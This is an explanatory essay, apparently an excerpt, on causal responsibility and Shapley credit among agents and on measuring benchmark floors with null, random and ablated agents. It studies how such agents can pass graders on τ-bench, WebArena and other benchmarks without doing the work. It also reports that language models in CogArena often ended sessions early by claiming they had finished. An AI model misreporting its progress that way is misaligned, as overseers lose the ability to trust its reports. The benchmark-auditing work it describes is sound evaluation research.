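Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test while holding some of the other variables fixed. Their original definition allowed variables to be fixed at values they never had, which gave wrong answers in some cases. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man kills a prisoner with his own gun. Under the original definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of the death. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore allows variables to be fixed only at their actual values.

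In the actual story, Billy's stone did not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's stone still hits the bottle and shatters it, whichever facts we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause. The definition also requires that a cause contain nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette starts a fire, the combination of dropping it and sneezing is not a cause of the fire.

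The imagined situation is odd because Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) concedes that holding facts fixed can at first seem ad hoc, but defends it as a way to isolate one path from cause to effect. Here it blocks the path through Billy's stone, leaving only the path through Suzy's.

The three measures give different results for two contributors:

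| Case | Without-it test | Shapley value | Halpern's 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | Each is a cause |
| Either enough, at the same moment | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Each is part of a joint cause |
| Either enough, but Suzy is first | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | Only Suzy's throw is a cause |

These verdicts depend on the model. If we leave out the variables that record which stone hit, Suzy and Billy become interchangeable and the last case becomes the same as the one above it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage, because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the world. For AI agents, this dependence on the model makes record-keeping important. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's software to fetch sensitive data. The log records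 the second agent's request but not who started the task, and no definition of cause can supply that missing information.

An act either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, so Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds degrees of responsibility. An act's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. When a candidate wins 6–5, the outcome depends on each supporter's vote, so each vote has degree 1. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before the outcome depends on any one vote, so each vote has degree 1/6. The six winning votes in the 6–5 election have degrees that add up to 6, so the degrees can't be read as shares of the credit.

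### When agents react to one another

Unlike stones, agents observe each other. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that this creates problems for both the but-for test and Halpern's 2015 definition. The paper studies agents that act in sequence, each with only partial information about the situation.

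In one of their stories, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either a victim's water or his wine. An assassin sees which, and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the 2015 definition, we may hold fixed that the poison went into the wine. The victim would then have lived if the antidote had gone there too, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so neither choice could have saved the victim.

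The but-for test can produce an absurd result. In one example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second opportunity. Both actions have to change, so under the test, the cause of death is the poisoning together with the later decision not to poison.

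Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by tracking what each agent knew when it acted. They start with the smallest set of actions that would have to change to alter the outcome. An action in this set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Otherwise, the action is a condition of the comparison. The assassin's failure to poison the water a second time is such a condition, and the first poisoning is the cause. In the other story, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard is not part of the cause.

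They also found that an agent can reduce its degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula by being more persistent. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of ½, because two actions must change to save the victim. The revised formula leaves out the extra changes that an agent's own later actions would have made necessary, so both assassins get a degree of 1.

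To test how often the definitions differ, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game in which two teams of two bid cards for prizes. They analysed 50 games at each of five deck sizes, all of which the team under study did not win. At one deck size, where that team took 12 actions per game, the 2015 definition treated at least two actions as causes when they should have counted only as conditions, in at least half of the games. The but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting such errors changed the players' combined degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. These percentages come from the worst games and don't show the usual size of the effect.

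Unlike an investigator, the researchers who ran the simulations knew every player's policy and every chance event, and could search through the alternatives exhaustively. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaced the exhaustive search with a faster approximate one, since exact answers take too much computation in larger problems. An investigator who doesn't know the chance events may not be able to recover the right degrees of responsibility even with unlimited computation.

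### Should people aim for a high Shapley value?

Sempere goes beyond assigning credit for past events and argues that people trying to do good should choose whatever gives them the highest Shapley value.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. A joint project needs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Each donor could instead fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and does 10 units. If both give to the joint project, each can claim to have added 15 units, because the project would have failed if either gift had been missing. That looks better than 10, but the two separate projects would have done 20 units in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so choosing the higher value leads to the better result.

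*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a similar argument about three COVID-19 vaccines. If each team has an independent 50% chance of success, each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5%, far less than the 87.5% chance that at least one team succeeds. Funders who valued each team by the difference it would make, assuming the other two would go ahead anyway, could turn down all three even when the whole effort was well worth paying for.

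The philosopher Toby Ord replied, in a comment that Sempere quotes, that it matters whether the others have already decided. Suppose Bob has already paid for half of the joint project, and Alice can either complete it and produce 15 units or go elsewhere and produce 10. She should complete it, but if she simply compared Shapley values, she would go elsewhere, because hers is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the alternative. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as part of the environment and sharing credit only among people who are still deciding. Alice is then the only contributor, with a Shapley value of 15. Sempere objects that this invites manipulation, because anyone could commit early to a favourite project and leave others to adjust.

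Each of Alice's two calculations is correct for a different situation. She should give to the joint project if Bob will do so whatever she does, and to a separate project if Bob is going to fund a separate one. Counting the difference each gift makes misleads them only when each treats the other's gift to the joint project as fixed although both could still change their minds, and they can solve that by talking to each other.

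Aiming for a high Shapley value can also lead people to do redundant work. A commenter on the vaccine post gave an example in which success is worth 8, each attempt costs 2, and three teams each have a 50% chance of succeeding.

| Teams taking part | Expected value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The third team reduces the net benefit by 1. Yet when all three take part, Shapley values divide the remaining net benefit of 1 equally, so each team gets ⅓. A team that joins whenever its share is positive will therefore join. The post's author accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for such choices, but complained that advice to model the alternatives better doesn't explain how people should cooperate.

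*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) revives the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that people choosing what to do should look only at the difference their choice makes. Suppose four people can together save 100 lives, and the mission fails if any of them leaves. One of them could instead save 50 lives alone. An equal share of the mission is only 25 lives, so someone aiming for the largest share would leave, and 50 more people would die. According to the essay, if three people are each indispensable to saving three lives, each can be credited with all three, even though the credits add up to nine.

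The rescue example counts against equal shares but not against the Shapley value, which takes into account that one rescuer could save 50 people alone. That rescuer adds 50 by joining first, second or third and 100 by joining last, for an average of 62.5. This is more than the 50 for leaving, so the Shapley value also favours staying. The essay's robot example is harder to answer. Paying someone $100 to deliver life-saving medicine does as much good as paying $100 for a robot to deliver it, but a rule that shares credit only with people makes the robot look twice as good. The difference an action makes is a better guide to what to do than a share of the credit, provided it includes how others will respond.

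### When fair credit favours the worse route

Even when credit is only a reward for finished work, people may change how they work to earn more of it. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved in *It Pays to Brag?* (November 2026) that some basic fairness conditions can reward a creator for choosing a worse way of reaching a result. A programmer, for instance, might choose between building a feature on someone else's library and writing everything from scratch.

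In their model, the creator chooses one route from several. For every route x and group S, v(S, x) is the value that S contributes to the result by that route. The total for all contributors, v(N, x), is the route's value to society. A credit rule looks at all these values and at the route r actually taken, and gives each contributor a share that cannot be negative. Doron-Arad and Mossel impose three conditions:

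- The shares add up to the social value of the route taken.
- Anyone who contributes nothing to any route gets nothing.
- Overlapping contributions don't earn extra credit when considered together. This condition, called submodularity, is weaker than Shapley's additivity. Take two tables of values, v and w, and form one table from the larger entry in each position and another from the smaller. Nobody's combined credit under the new tables may exceed their combined credit under v and w.

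A rule that meets these conditions cannot also consider the routes not taken, although the conditions seem to allow it. For example, it cannot give a programmer less credit for rewriting a library because that library was freely available. The proof has four steps.

1. Split v into two tables. One keeps the values for the route taken and has zeros everywhere else. The other keeps the values for the unused routes and has zeros for the route taken.
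2. In the table of unused routes, the route taken has a total value of zero. The shares must add up to zero and can't be negative, so that table gives nobody any credit.
3. In every position, at least one of the two tables has a zero. Taking the larger entry each time therefore gives back v, and taking the smaller gives a table of zeros, which also earns nobody credit. By submodularity, nobody's credit under v can exceed their credit under the table for the route taken.
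4. Under both tables the shares add up to the same total, the value of the route taken. If nobody gets more under v and the totals are equal, nobody gets less either. Everyone's credit is therefore exactly what it would be if the other routes did not exist.

An example with two routes shows the harm. A creator can work alone and produce a result worth 0.01, or produce a result worth 1 that rests entirely on someone else's earlier work. The creator gets 0.01 in credit for the first and nothing for the second, so a creator who wants credit picks the first, which is worth a hundredth as much. The 0.01 could be any positive number, however small, so there is no limit to how many times more the other result could be worth to society.

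The example is extreme because the creator adds nothing to the better route. If choosing and fitting the library earned even 0.02 in credit, the programmer would use it. The theorem shows that fair rules cannot always reward the best route, but not how often they fail. The temptation is still familiar, and an AI agent that developers train or pay according to its own share of the credit would have the same incentive to rewrite what it could reuse.

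Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that dropping submodularity removes the conflict. One rule then works: divide the value of the chosen route equally among everyone who could have contributed to any route. The creator's share is a fixed fraction of the total, so the best route for society is also the best for the creator. But the rule gives as much to someone whose work nobody used as to the person who did most of the work.

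Counterfactuals can still affect credit under the theorem, because it takes the value of each group on the chosen route as given, and those values can depend on what would have happened otherwise. An evaluator might decide that, without a particular library, the team would have used the next-best one. The library's contribution is then only its advantage over that substitute. Mu and Najib similarly assumed that an absent car would have tried to stop.

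### Deploying, rewarding and holding responsible

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent still needs the difference between results with and without it, which is 15 closures per 100 tickets in the support queue. If the agent costs as much as 18 closures are worth, deploying it loses the company the value of 3 closures. Someone who used the Shapley value of 22.5 would instead expect a gain worth 4.5 closures. Similarly, a second agent that could do only what the first already does may have a Shapley value of ½, but adding it is worth nothing to the company except as a backup.

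The Shapley value works better for dividing a fixed reward after contributors have finished their work than as a rule announced in advance. The contributors would first have to agree on who counts as a separate contributor and what would have happened without each one, which is often what people disagree about when an AI system gets credit for a discovery. A company that announces the rule in advance should expect some contributors to duplicate work or avoid other people's tools. The company would do better to choose the team and the method itself, and use the Shapley value only to split the payment.

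Determining who is responsible for a particular harm requires an analysis of actual causation, adjusted for what each agent knew. Halpern gives the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility each should have expected to bear.

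Suppose agent A deletes a customer's account by mistake, and agent B would have made the same mistake a minute later. A caused the deletion and is responsible for it even though B would have done the same. But switching off A alone would not have saved the account, so the company has to fix both agents.

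## Running agents that do nothing or act at random

The easiest way to find out how much of a score an agent earned is to run the evaluation with a policy that has no ability, keeping the tasks, tools, simulated customers, time limits and grader the same. This can be a random policy or a null policy, which ends every episode immediately or submits an empty answer. The score it gets is the benchmark's floor.

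This control takes little time or compute. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) checked three benchmarks with prepared submissions, some of them empty. The run took seconds and did not use a language model. Yet few benchmark developers had published a floor, and several floors were high.

### Doing nothing at the airline desk

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records, changes them where the company's written policy allows it, and says goodbye. One set of tasks concerns an airline and the other a shop. The grader compares the database at the end of the episode with the correct final database, and on some tasks it also checks that the agent's replies contain a particular piece of text.

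Some of the requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, finds the rule and refuses, so the correct final database is identical to the starting one. An agent that never answers the customer also leaves the database unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran an agent that returned immediately without doing anything. It passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

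The do-nothing agent's advantage grows when the benchmark measures consistency. τ-bench's stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent passes the same task in all k attempts. A do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. An agent with a 35% chance of passing each task would pass all four of four attempts only 1.5% of the time (0.35⁴).

Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied to every customer with the entire contents of the database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. The small gain came from tasks where the grader checked whether a required text appeared anywhere in the reply, since the database contained that text.

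Zhang and colleagues later ran the official grader for the shop tasks on an empty episode, and it passed 5 of 115 (4.3%). The other paper's 6% would be about 7 tasks, and neither paper explains the difference. Both put the shop's floor at a few percent, so the serious problem is in the airline set. Zhang and colleagues had otherwise found the grader sound, since it gave full marks to a correct episode and none to the same episode with one database entry corrupted. But a grader can catch every wrong change to a database and still pass an agent that makes no changes. Their summary of the audit gives τ-bench a pass for its floor, despite the five tasks.

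Other people found different faults in the airline tasks. HAL, Princeton University's public leaderboard for agents, has two versions of the set. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 tasks and warns that 24 of them have known problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves those 24 out, for these reasons:

- Some answer keys were simply wrong, for example about a passenger's details.
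- Some keys contradicted the airline's policy. They required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy said it must not cancel, or to issue a certificate to a customer who did not qualify.
- Some descriptions were ambiguous or left out necessary information.
- Some tasks involved dates that had already passed, which made the requested action impossible.

The leaderboard for the original set has 13 agents, with scores from 21.3% to 58.8%. Four score below 38%, so the do-nothing agent would have beaten them. Scores on the cleaned set run from 32.1% to 83.1%, but these higher scores are not necessarily a more accurate measure of the agents.

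The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the original 50 tasks. HAL removed 24 of the 50, but passing by doing nothing was not among its reasons for removing a task, and it does not report a do-nothing score for the 26 that remain. Based on the published figures, that score could be anywhere from zero, if HAL removed all 19, to 73% (19 of 26), if it removed none of them. Running the do-nothing agent once on the remaining tasks would determine the score.

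### Empty answers that pass

WebArena tests whether agents can find information and fill in forms on copies of real websites. Some of its questions have no answer, and the agent should reply that the question does not apply. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these replies also accepted an empty one, so an agent that returned nothing could get the same credit as one that recognized the request was impossible.

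An empty answer can also pass where a real one was possible. One task in WildClawBench, a collection of long everyday tasks, asks for a summary of a book chapter. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an episode in which the agent read the chapter and stopped. It submitted nothing and got a perfect score, although the benchmark's check had marked the submission as invalid. When Shao and colleagues took that check into account, the score dropped from 1 to 0. An agent that does nothing can get all these passes without tampering with the grader.

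For some tasks, the natural null policy is a constant answer, like the forecaster who says "no tornado" every day. KernelBench has agents write fast programs for graphics chips and tests the programs on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues noticed that in some tasks the inputs hardly affect the correct output. One example is the mean of a softmax. A softmax turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program that ignored its input and returned 1/n would be correct every time and very fast.

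Partial credit can produce a high floor even when the agent never passes a task. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. The original grader awarded points for six qualities, including completeness, efficiency and a well-kept log. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, submitted a tidy description and log with no records, and scored about 0.65 out of 1. This affected real models as well. In one test that left every step to the model, Llama-3.3-70B submitted no correct records in any of five runs, yet the original grader gave it 0.523 on average. Comparing the submitted records with the true ones reduced its score to zero.

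A benchmark can have a floor of zero. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard tests whether a model can write a correct instruction to a piece of software. Zhang and colleagues left the arguments empty on 400 of its tasks, and every attempt failed.

Zhu and colleagues turned the lessons from such cases into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. Three of its items concern floors. The correct answer should be too complex to guess, the correct final state should be too complex to reach by trivial changes, and the developers should publish the results of trivial agents. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Six had published results for humans, but only GAIA got credit for publishing results for a trivial agent. That credit was generous, because the agent was a search engine, which can do a good part of the work on questions that require looking things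 up.

The checklist can also miss faults. τ-bench received full marks on it for having manually verified answers and solvable tasks, but HAL later listed wrong answers and impossible tasks among the faults of τ-bench's airline set. An advantage of running a null policy is that nobody has to judge whether the developers were careful.

### A random key-presser takes ten psychology experiments

When a task requires a response at every step, an agent that does nothing just fails, so a random policy is the more informative control. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of this kind. Agents take ten psychology experiments in a web browser, as online volunteers do. The experiments include ones where they play repeated games, try to remember word pairs, or judge which emails are fraudulent.

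The score has three parts. Completion (15% of the total) measures whether the agent finished the experiment with valid responses. Accuracy (35%) compares its performance with that of human participants. The last part (50%) tests for patterns that people reliably show, such as being more accurate when a stimulus is clearer. Two of the ten experiments have no accuracy score, so the other parts count for more in those experiments.

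The random policy was a short script that pressed a random valid key on every trial. It completed each experiment ten times and averaged 31.3 points out of 100. Multiplying its results by the weights shows where those points came from.

| Part of the score | Random key-presser's result (0 to 1) | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1.000 | 16.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.159 | 4.5 |
| Human patterns | 0.184 | 10.2 |
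| Total | | 31.3 |

More than half of the floor score comes from reaching the end of the session. None of the four language models in the main study matched the script on completion, and the best scored 0.936. Most sessions that fell short did so because the model reported that it had finished too early. One of the four, a Qwen model, averaged 26.4 points overall, which is below the floor. It averaged 48.3 in the 41 of its 100 sessions that produced enough data to measure the patterns. Its low total therefore reflects stopping early more than responding badly, which comparing only the total with the floor would not show.

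The 10.2 points for human patterns look odd, since random keypresses should not resemble anybody's behaviour. Tests that came out significant by chance, the explanation Fernandez and colleagues give, can account for only a small part of them. In their results, the script fully passed 15 of 384 tests in total (4%), about what one would expect by chance. But a test also earns half marks if the effect points in the right direction without being significant, and random data often meets that condition. Most of the script's 0.184 must come from those half marks. When Fernandez and colleagues graded by effect size instead, the script's score fell to 0.072. The models' average also fell, from 0.490 to 0.357, so the gap between models and script only narrowed from 0.306 to 0.285. The floor depends partly on the grading method, which is one more reason to publish it next to the scores.

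The script also exposed bad tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, an earlier version of the benchmark required only some cooperation, which pressing keys at random also produces. To pass the replacement test, the agent must cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has just cooperated. In another game, players combine elements to discover new ones, and one test measured whether the agent preferred elements that lead to many others. Fernandez and colleagues dropped this test because random play happened to pick such elements often and so passed automatically. They tightened two other tests in the same game by requiring the agent to beat the highest rates that random play reached. In the version they report, the script fails every one of the benchmark's 39 tests in more than half of its sessions.

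In one experiment, the agent harvests a patch that yields less and less, and has to decide when moving to a fresh one is worth the penalty. All four models did worse than the script, even counting only the sessions with enough data. The script scored 32.6 points and the models between 24.9 and 30.2. The models stayed put on 96% of decisions, so they made the best choice less often than random choice would have. This suggests that one control is too few. A policy that always stays would have been a good second one, because it is close to what the models did.

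Measuring the floor takes more care with a random agent than with one that does nothing. If random play passes a task 1% of the time, ten runs have about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of producing no passes, which would make the floor look like zero. The random agent should also get as many attempts as the agents being tested, because a 5% chance of passing per attempt becomes a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. CogArena falls a little short of this standard in the game of combining elements, where the script made 80 attempts and the models could make up to 200.

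### Scores that start from a reference

Some designers build the baseline into the score. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, agents operate a simulated electricity grid, and doing nothing scores 0 by definition. Engineers design grids to cope with ordinary disturbances, so counting only the hours without a blackout would credit an agent with the engineers' work. An agent gets a positive score only if it does better than leaving the switches alone, and a negative score if its switching makes matters worse.

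In other settings it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean. A greenhouse always has some temperature and some amount of light, so the useful comparison is with whatever growers normally choose. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gave agents a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year. A crop takes 180 days, and an agent can stop one early only by throwing it away. At the end, the agent recommends a climate setting, and the score is the profit per square metre that this setting would earn in weather the agent has not seen. The built-in reference is a standard grower's setting, used without any experiments.

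| Who chose the setting | Before any experiments (€/m²) | After a year of experiments (€/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grower's setting | 29.34 | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Numerical optimizer | – | 33.62 |

All three language models recommended a better setting after the year than before it, although the improvement was statistically clear only for DeepSeek. DeepSeek improved the most on its own first guess, by 2.65 euros, but still finished last, 1.32 euros below a setting that the owner could have had for free. After a year of work, each model's result was within 2 euros of the result from the grower's setting, and Ding and Feng had decided in advance to treat a difference that small as negligible.

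Nobody told the models the grower's setting, whereas the optimizer started from it and gained 4.28 euros. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models would have added if they had started from ordinary practice, as an agent in a real greenhouse presumably would. The optimizer's gain does show that it was possible to improve on the grower's setting.

The reference also helped keep a weak competitor out of the study. In a pilot, a plainer version of the optimizer did worse than the grower's setting, so Ding and Feng replaced it. If they had kept it and left out the grower's setting, the language models would probably have looked much better than they were.

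### Why subtracting the floor is not enough

Subtracting a high floor, or using the rescaled score with zero set at the floor, corrects the average but can hide large differences between agents.

Take the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 19 of which an agent can pass by doing nothing, and two invented agents.

| | The 19 tasks that need no action | The 31 tasks that need action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
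| Do-nothing agent | 19 | 0 | 19 (38%) |
| Agent A | 19 | 0 | 19 (38%) |
| Agent B | 10 | 9 | 19 (38%) |

Subtracting the floor leaves both A and B with zero. But A did only what an empty program could do, while B handled nine requests that needed real work and mishandled nine that it should have turned down. An airline would want to know both facts about B, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

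These are the caused and prevented successes of the support queue, where the totals gave only a range for each. On a benchmark the evaluator can run the same task twice, once with the agent and once with the null policy. B's nine caused and nine prevented successes are therefore a matter of counting. (If the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, the evaluator needs several runs per task and gets rates instead of counts.)

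An agent's total score gives little information about how many of the 31 tasks that needed action it solved, unless the score is split between those tasks and the 19 that needed none. The GPT-4o agent's 35% corresponds to 17.5 tasks out of 50. It could have solved anywhere from none of the tasks that needed action, if all 17.5 were among the 19, to 56% of them, if none were. Even the highest score on HAL's leaderboard for the original set, 58.8%, is compatible with solving anywhere from 34% to 95% of the 31.

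The split also lets a company adjust for its own customers. The benchmark's mix of requests is the designers' choice, and real callers may ask for impossible things much less often than 38% of the time. Suppose only 5% of an airline's requests are impossible and the agents' success rates carry over. Agent A would then get 5% of requests right. Agent B would get 30%, since it passes 10 of 19 impossible requests (53%) and 9 of 31 possible ones (29%):

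0.05 × 53% + 0.95 × 29% ≈ 30%.

A random policy passes each task with some probability, which serves as that task's floor. The evaluator can group the tasks by how often the random policy passes them. An agent that does well only on tasks the random policy usually passes has shown little skill.

### Restraint as a skill

One defense of the 19 tasks is that restraint is a skill. An agent that refunds every non-refundable ticket is expensive, and a test containing only requests that can be granted would not reveal the problem. On this view, the do-nothing agent passes because it handles those cases correctly, and nothing needs correcting.

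The defence is right that the 19 tasks should not be deleted, because without them an agent that agreed to everything would not be penalised for it. But passing one of these tasks does not show restraint. The agent may have checked the fare rules and refused, or it may have crashed, misunderstood the customer or failed to find the cancel button. A customer who received no reply would also disagree that the agent had handled the case correctly.

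A better test pairs each task where the agent should do nothing with a nearly identical one where it should act. For example, two customers ask in the same words to cancel similar bookings, and the only relevant difference is that one ticket is refundable. The agent has to look up the fares to find out which. It passes the pair only if it cancels the refundable booking and refuses to cancel the other.

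| Agent's behaviour | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | 0% |
| Cancels every ticket | Fail | Pass | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | Pass half the time | Pass half the time | 25% |
| Checks the fare and follows the rule | Pass | Pass | 100% |

An agent that ignores the fare can't do better than the coin flip. If it refuses with probability q whatever the ticket, it passes a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than ¼. The evaluator has to give credit only when the agent gets both halves of a pair right. If each half earned half a mark, the do-nothing agent would score 50% again.

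Pairs have some drawbacks. An agent that judges both cases correctly but makes a mistake while entering the refund fails the whole pair, so the evaluator should also publish the results for each half. The wording must not give the answer away, because if customers with non-refundable tickets always sound apologetic, an agent can pass by reading their tone. Somebody also has to write the extra tasks, at most 19 for τ-bench's airline set and fewer if some of the existing 31 already have a suitable partner.

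## Taking away the agent's observations, model or scaffold

Agents that do nothing or act at random show how much of a benchmark score takes no skill, but not which part of a working agent is responsible for the rest. To find that out, researchers use ablation: they remove one part, run the same tasks again and compare the scores. They may withhold something the agent observes (such as news, for a trading agent), replace the agent with a simple program, or remove its scaffold. If the score doesn't drop, the missing part wasn't responsible for it.

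### Navigators that could not see

In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent gets directions in English and must follow them through photographs of a real house. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained versions of a published agent with zeros in place of the images, the directions or both. They used one training method that moved the agent along the correct route whatever it chose, and another that let it follow its own choices.

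| What the agent received | Success in unfamiliar houses, first method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Directions and images | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Directions only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Untrained program that walks up to five steps in a random direction | 16.3% | 16.3% |

With the first method, the blind agent scored higher than the one that could see. Even the agent with neither input, which knew only its last move and which moves were possible, scored slightly higher than the untrained program, because the routes have regularities, such as rarely turning left straight after turning right. A random baseline doesn't capture these regularities, so Thomason and colleagues recommended also publishing the scores of agents with one kind of input.

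With the second training method, the agent scored 7.9 points higher when it could see the images than when it could not. The images were therefore useful, but the agent trained by the first method had not learned to use them. A blind score depends on how the agent was trained as well as on the benchmark.

In a related test, agents answered questions about a house, such as the colour of the bathtub. Always giving the most common answer was right 19.8% of the time. A model that got only the question reached 48.8%. Half of the bathtubs were grey, for example, so a model could often guess their colour without seeing them. A model that also saw the house reached 64.0%. In another question set, the objects were arranged at random, and a model without vision did no better than always giving the most common answer (41.7%), while a model with vision reached 88.3%.

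Some newer benchmarks include this check. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2* (2026) replaced every image in a robot-planning benchmark with a black one, and every model then completed almost no tasks. One model still scored about 20% for partial progress, so a benchmark can pass the blind test on one measure and fail it on another.

### Drivers without cameras

Blind agents caused more trouble in self-driving car research. A common test used nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and its error was the average distance from the path the human driver took. The test is open-loop, meaning the planner's choices never affect what happens next.

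Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small planning network that they called an "impractical toy". It had no cameras or laser scanner, and received the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight on. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known planners that used cameras.

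The comparison with UniAD was somewhat unfair because the version compared did not use the car's own motion. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, gave UniAD this information. They also removed the recent path from the blind planner's inputs, since a human driver had produced that path, and added a second measure, how often the proposed path hit the edge of the road.

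| Planner | Average error | Paths hitting the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going straight at the same speed | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| Blind planner | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank camera images | 0.46 m | 3.71% |
| UniAD with the car's own motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |

When Li and colleagues gave the driving model VAD blank images, it couldn't detect anything around the car, but its planning error rose by only 9 centimetres. When they halved the speed reading instead, the error rose to 3.19 metres. This is largely because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the recordings.

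Both camera planners did better than the blind one on the kerb measure. But this measure is also flawed, because a planner can do well on it by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still and hit the kerb only 1.23% of the time.

Later benchmarks changed the scenes and the scoring. *NAVSIM* (2024) simulates four seconds of the proposed path, then scores collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. On the original recordings, a simple policy of keeping the same speed and heading scored 79%, and human drivers scored 91%. The designers removed every scene where the simple policy scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the simple policy scored 22% and the humans 95%.

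This filter worked against only one simple policy. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists a NAVSIM score of 65.6 for a trained planner given only data on the car's own motion, and 94.6 for a recent camera planner. The gap is now large, but someone who checked only the 22% would miss most of what the motion-only planner can score.

Researchers also rely more on closed-loop tests, where the planner drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between distance from the human path and closed-loop performance. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the default benchmark for planners of this kind is now Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 routes. Closed-loop tests still allow shortcuts, since planners that receive points along the route can learn to steer towards the next point. Researchers have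 credited some of the resulting gains to better designs.

### A plain search in place of a web agent

An evaluator can also replace the agent with a much simpler one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) did this in *An Illusion of Progress?*, using WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites where leading agents had reported success rates close to 90%. Their search agent wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It completed 51 of 100 sampled tasks. Roughly half of the benchmark therefore does not test whether an agent can navigate a website.

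Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites, and had people grade the results.

| Agent (early 2025) | Success on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |
| Plain search agent | 22% |

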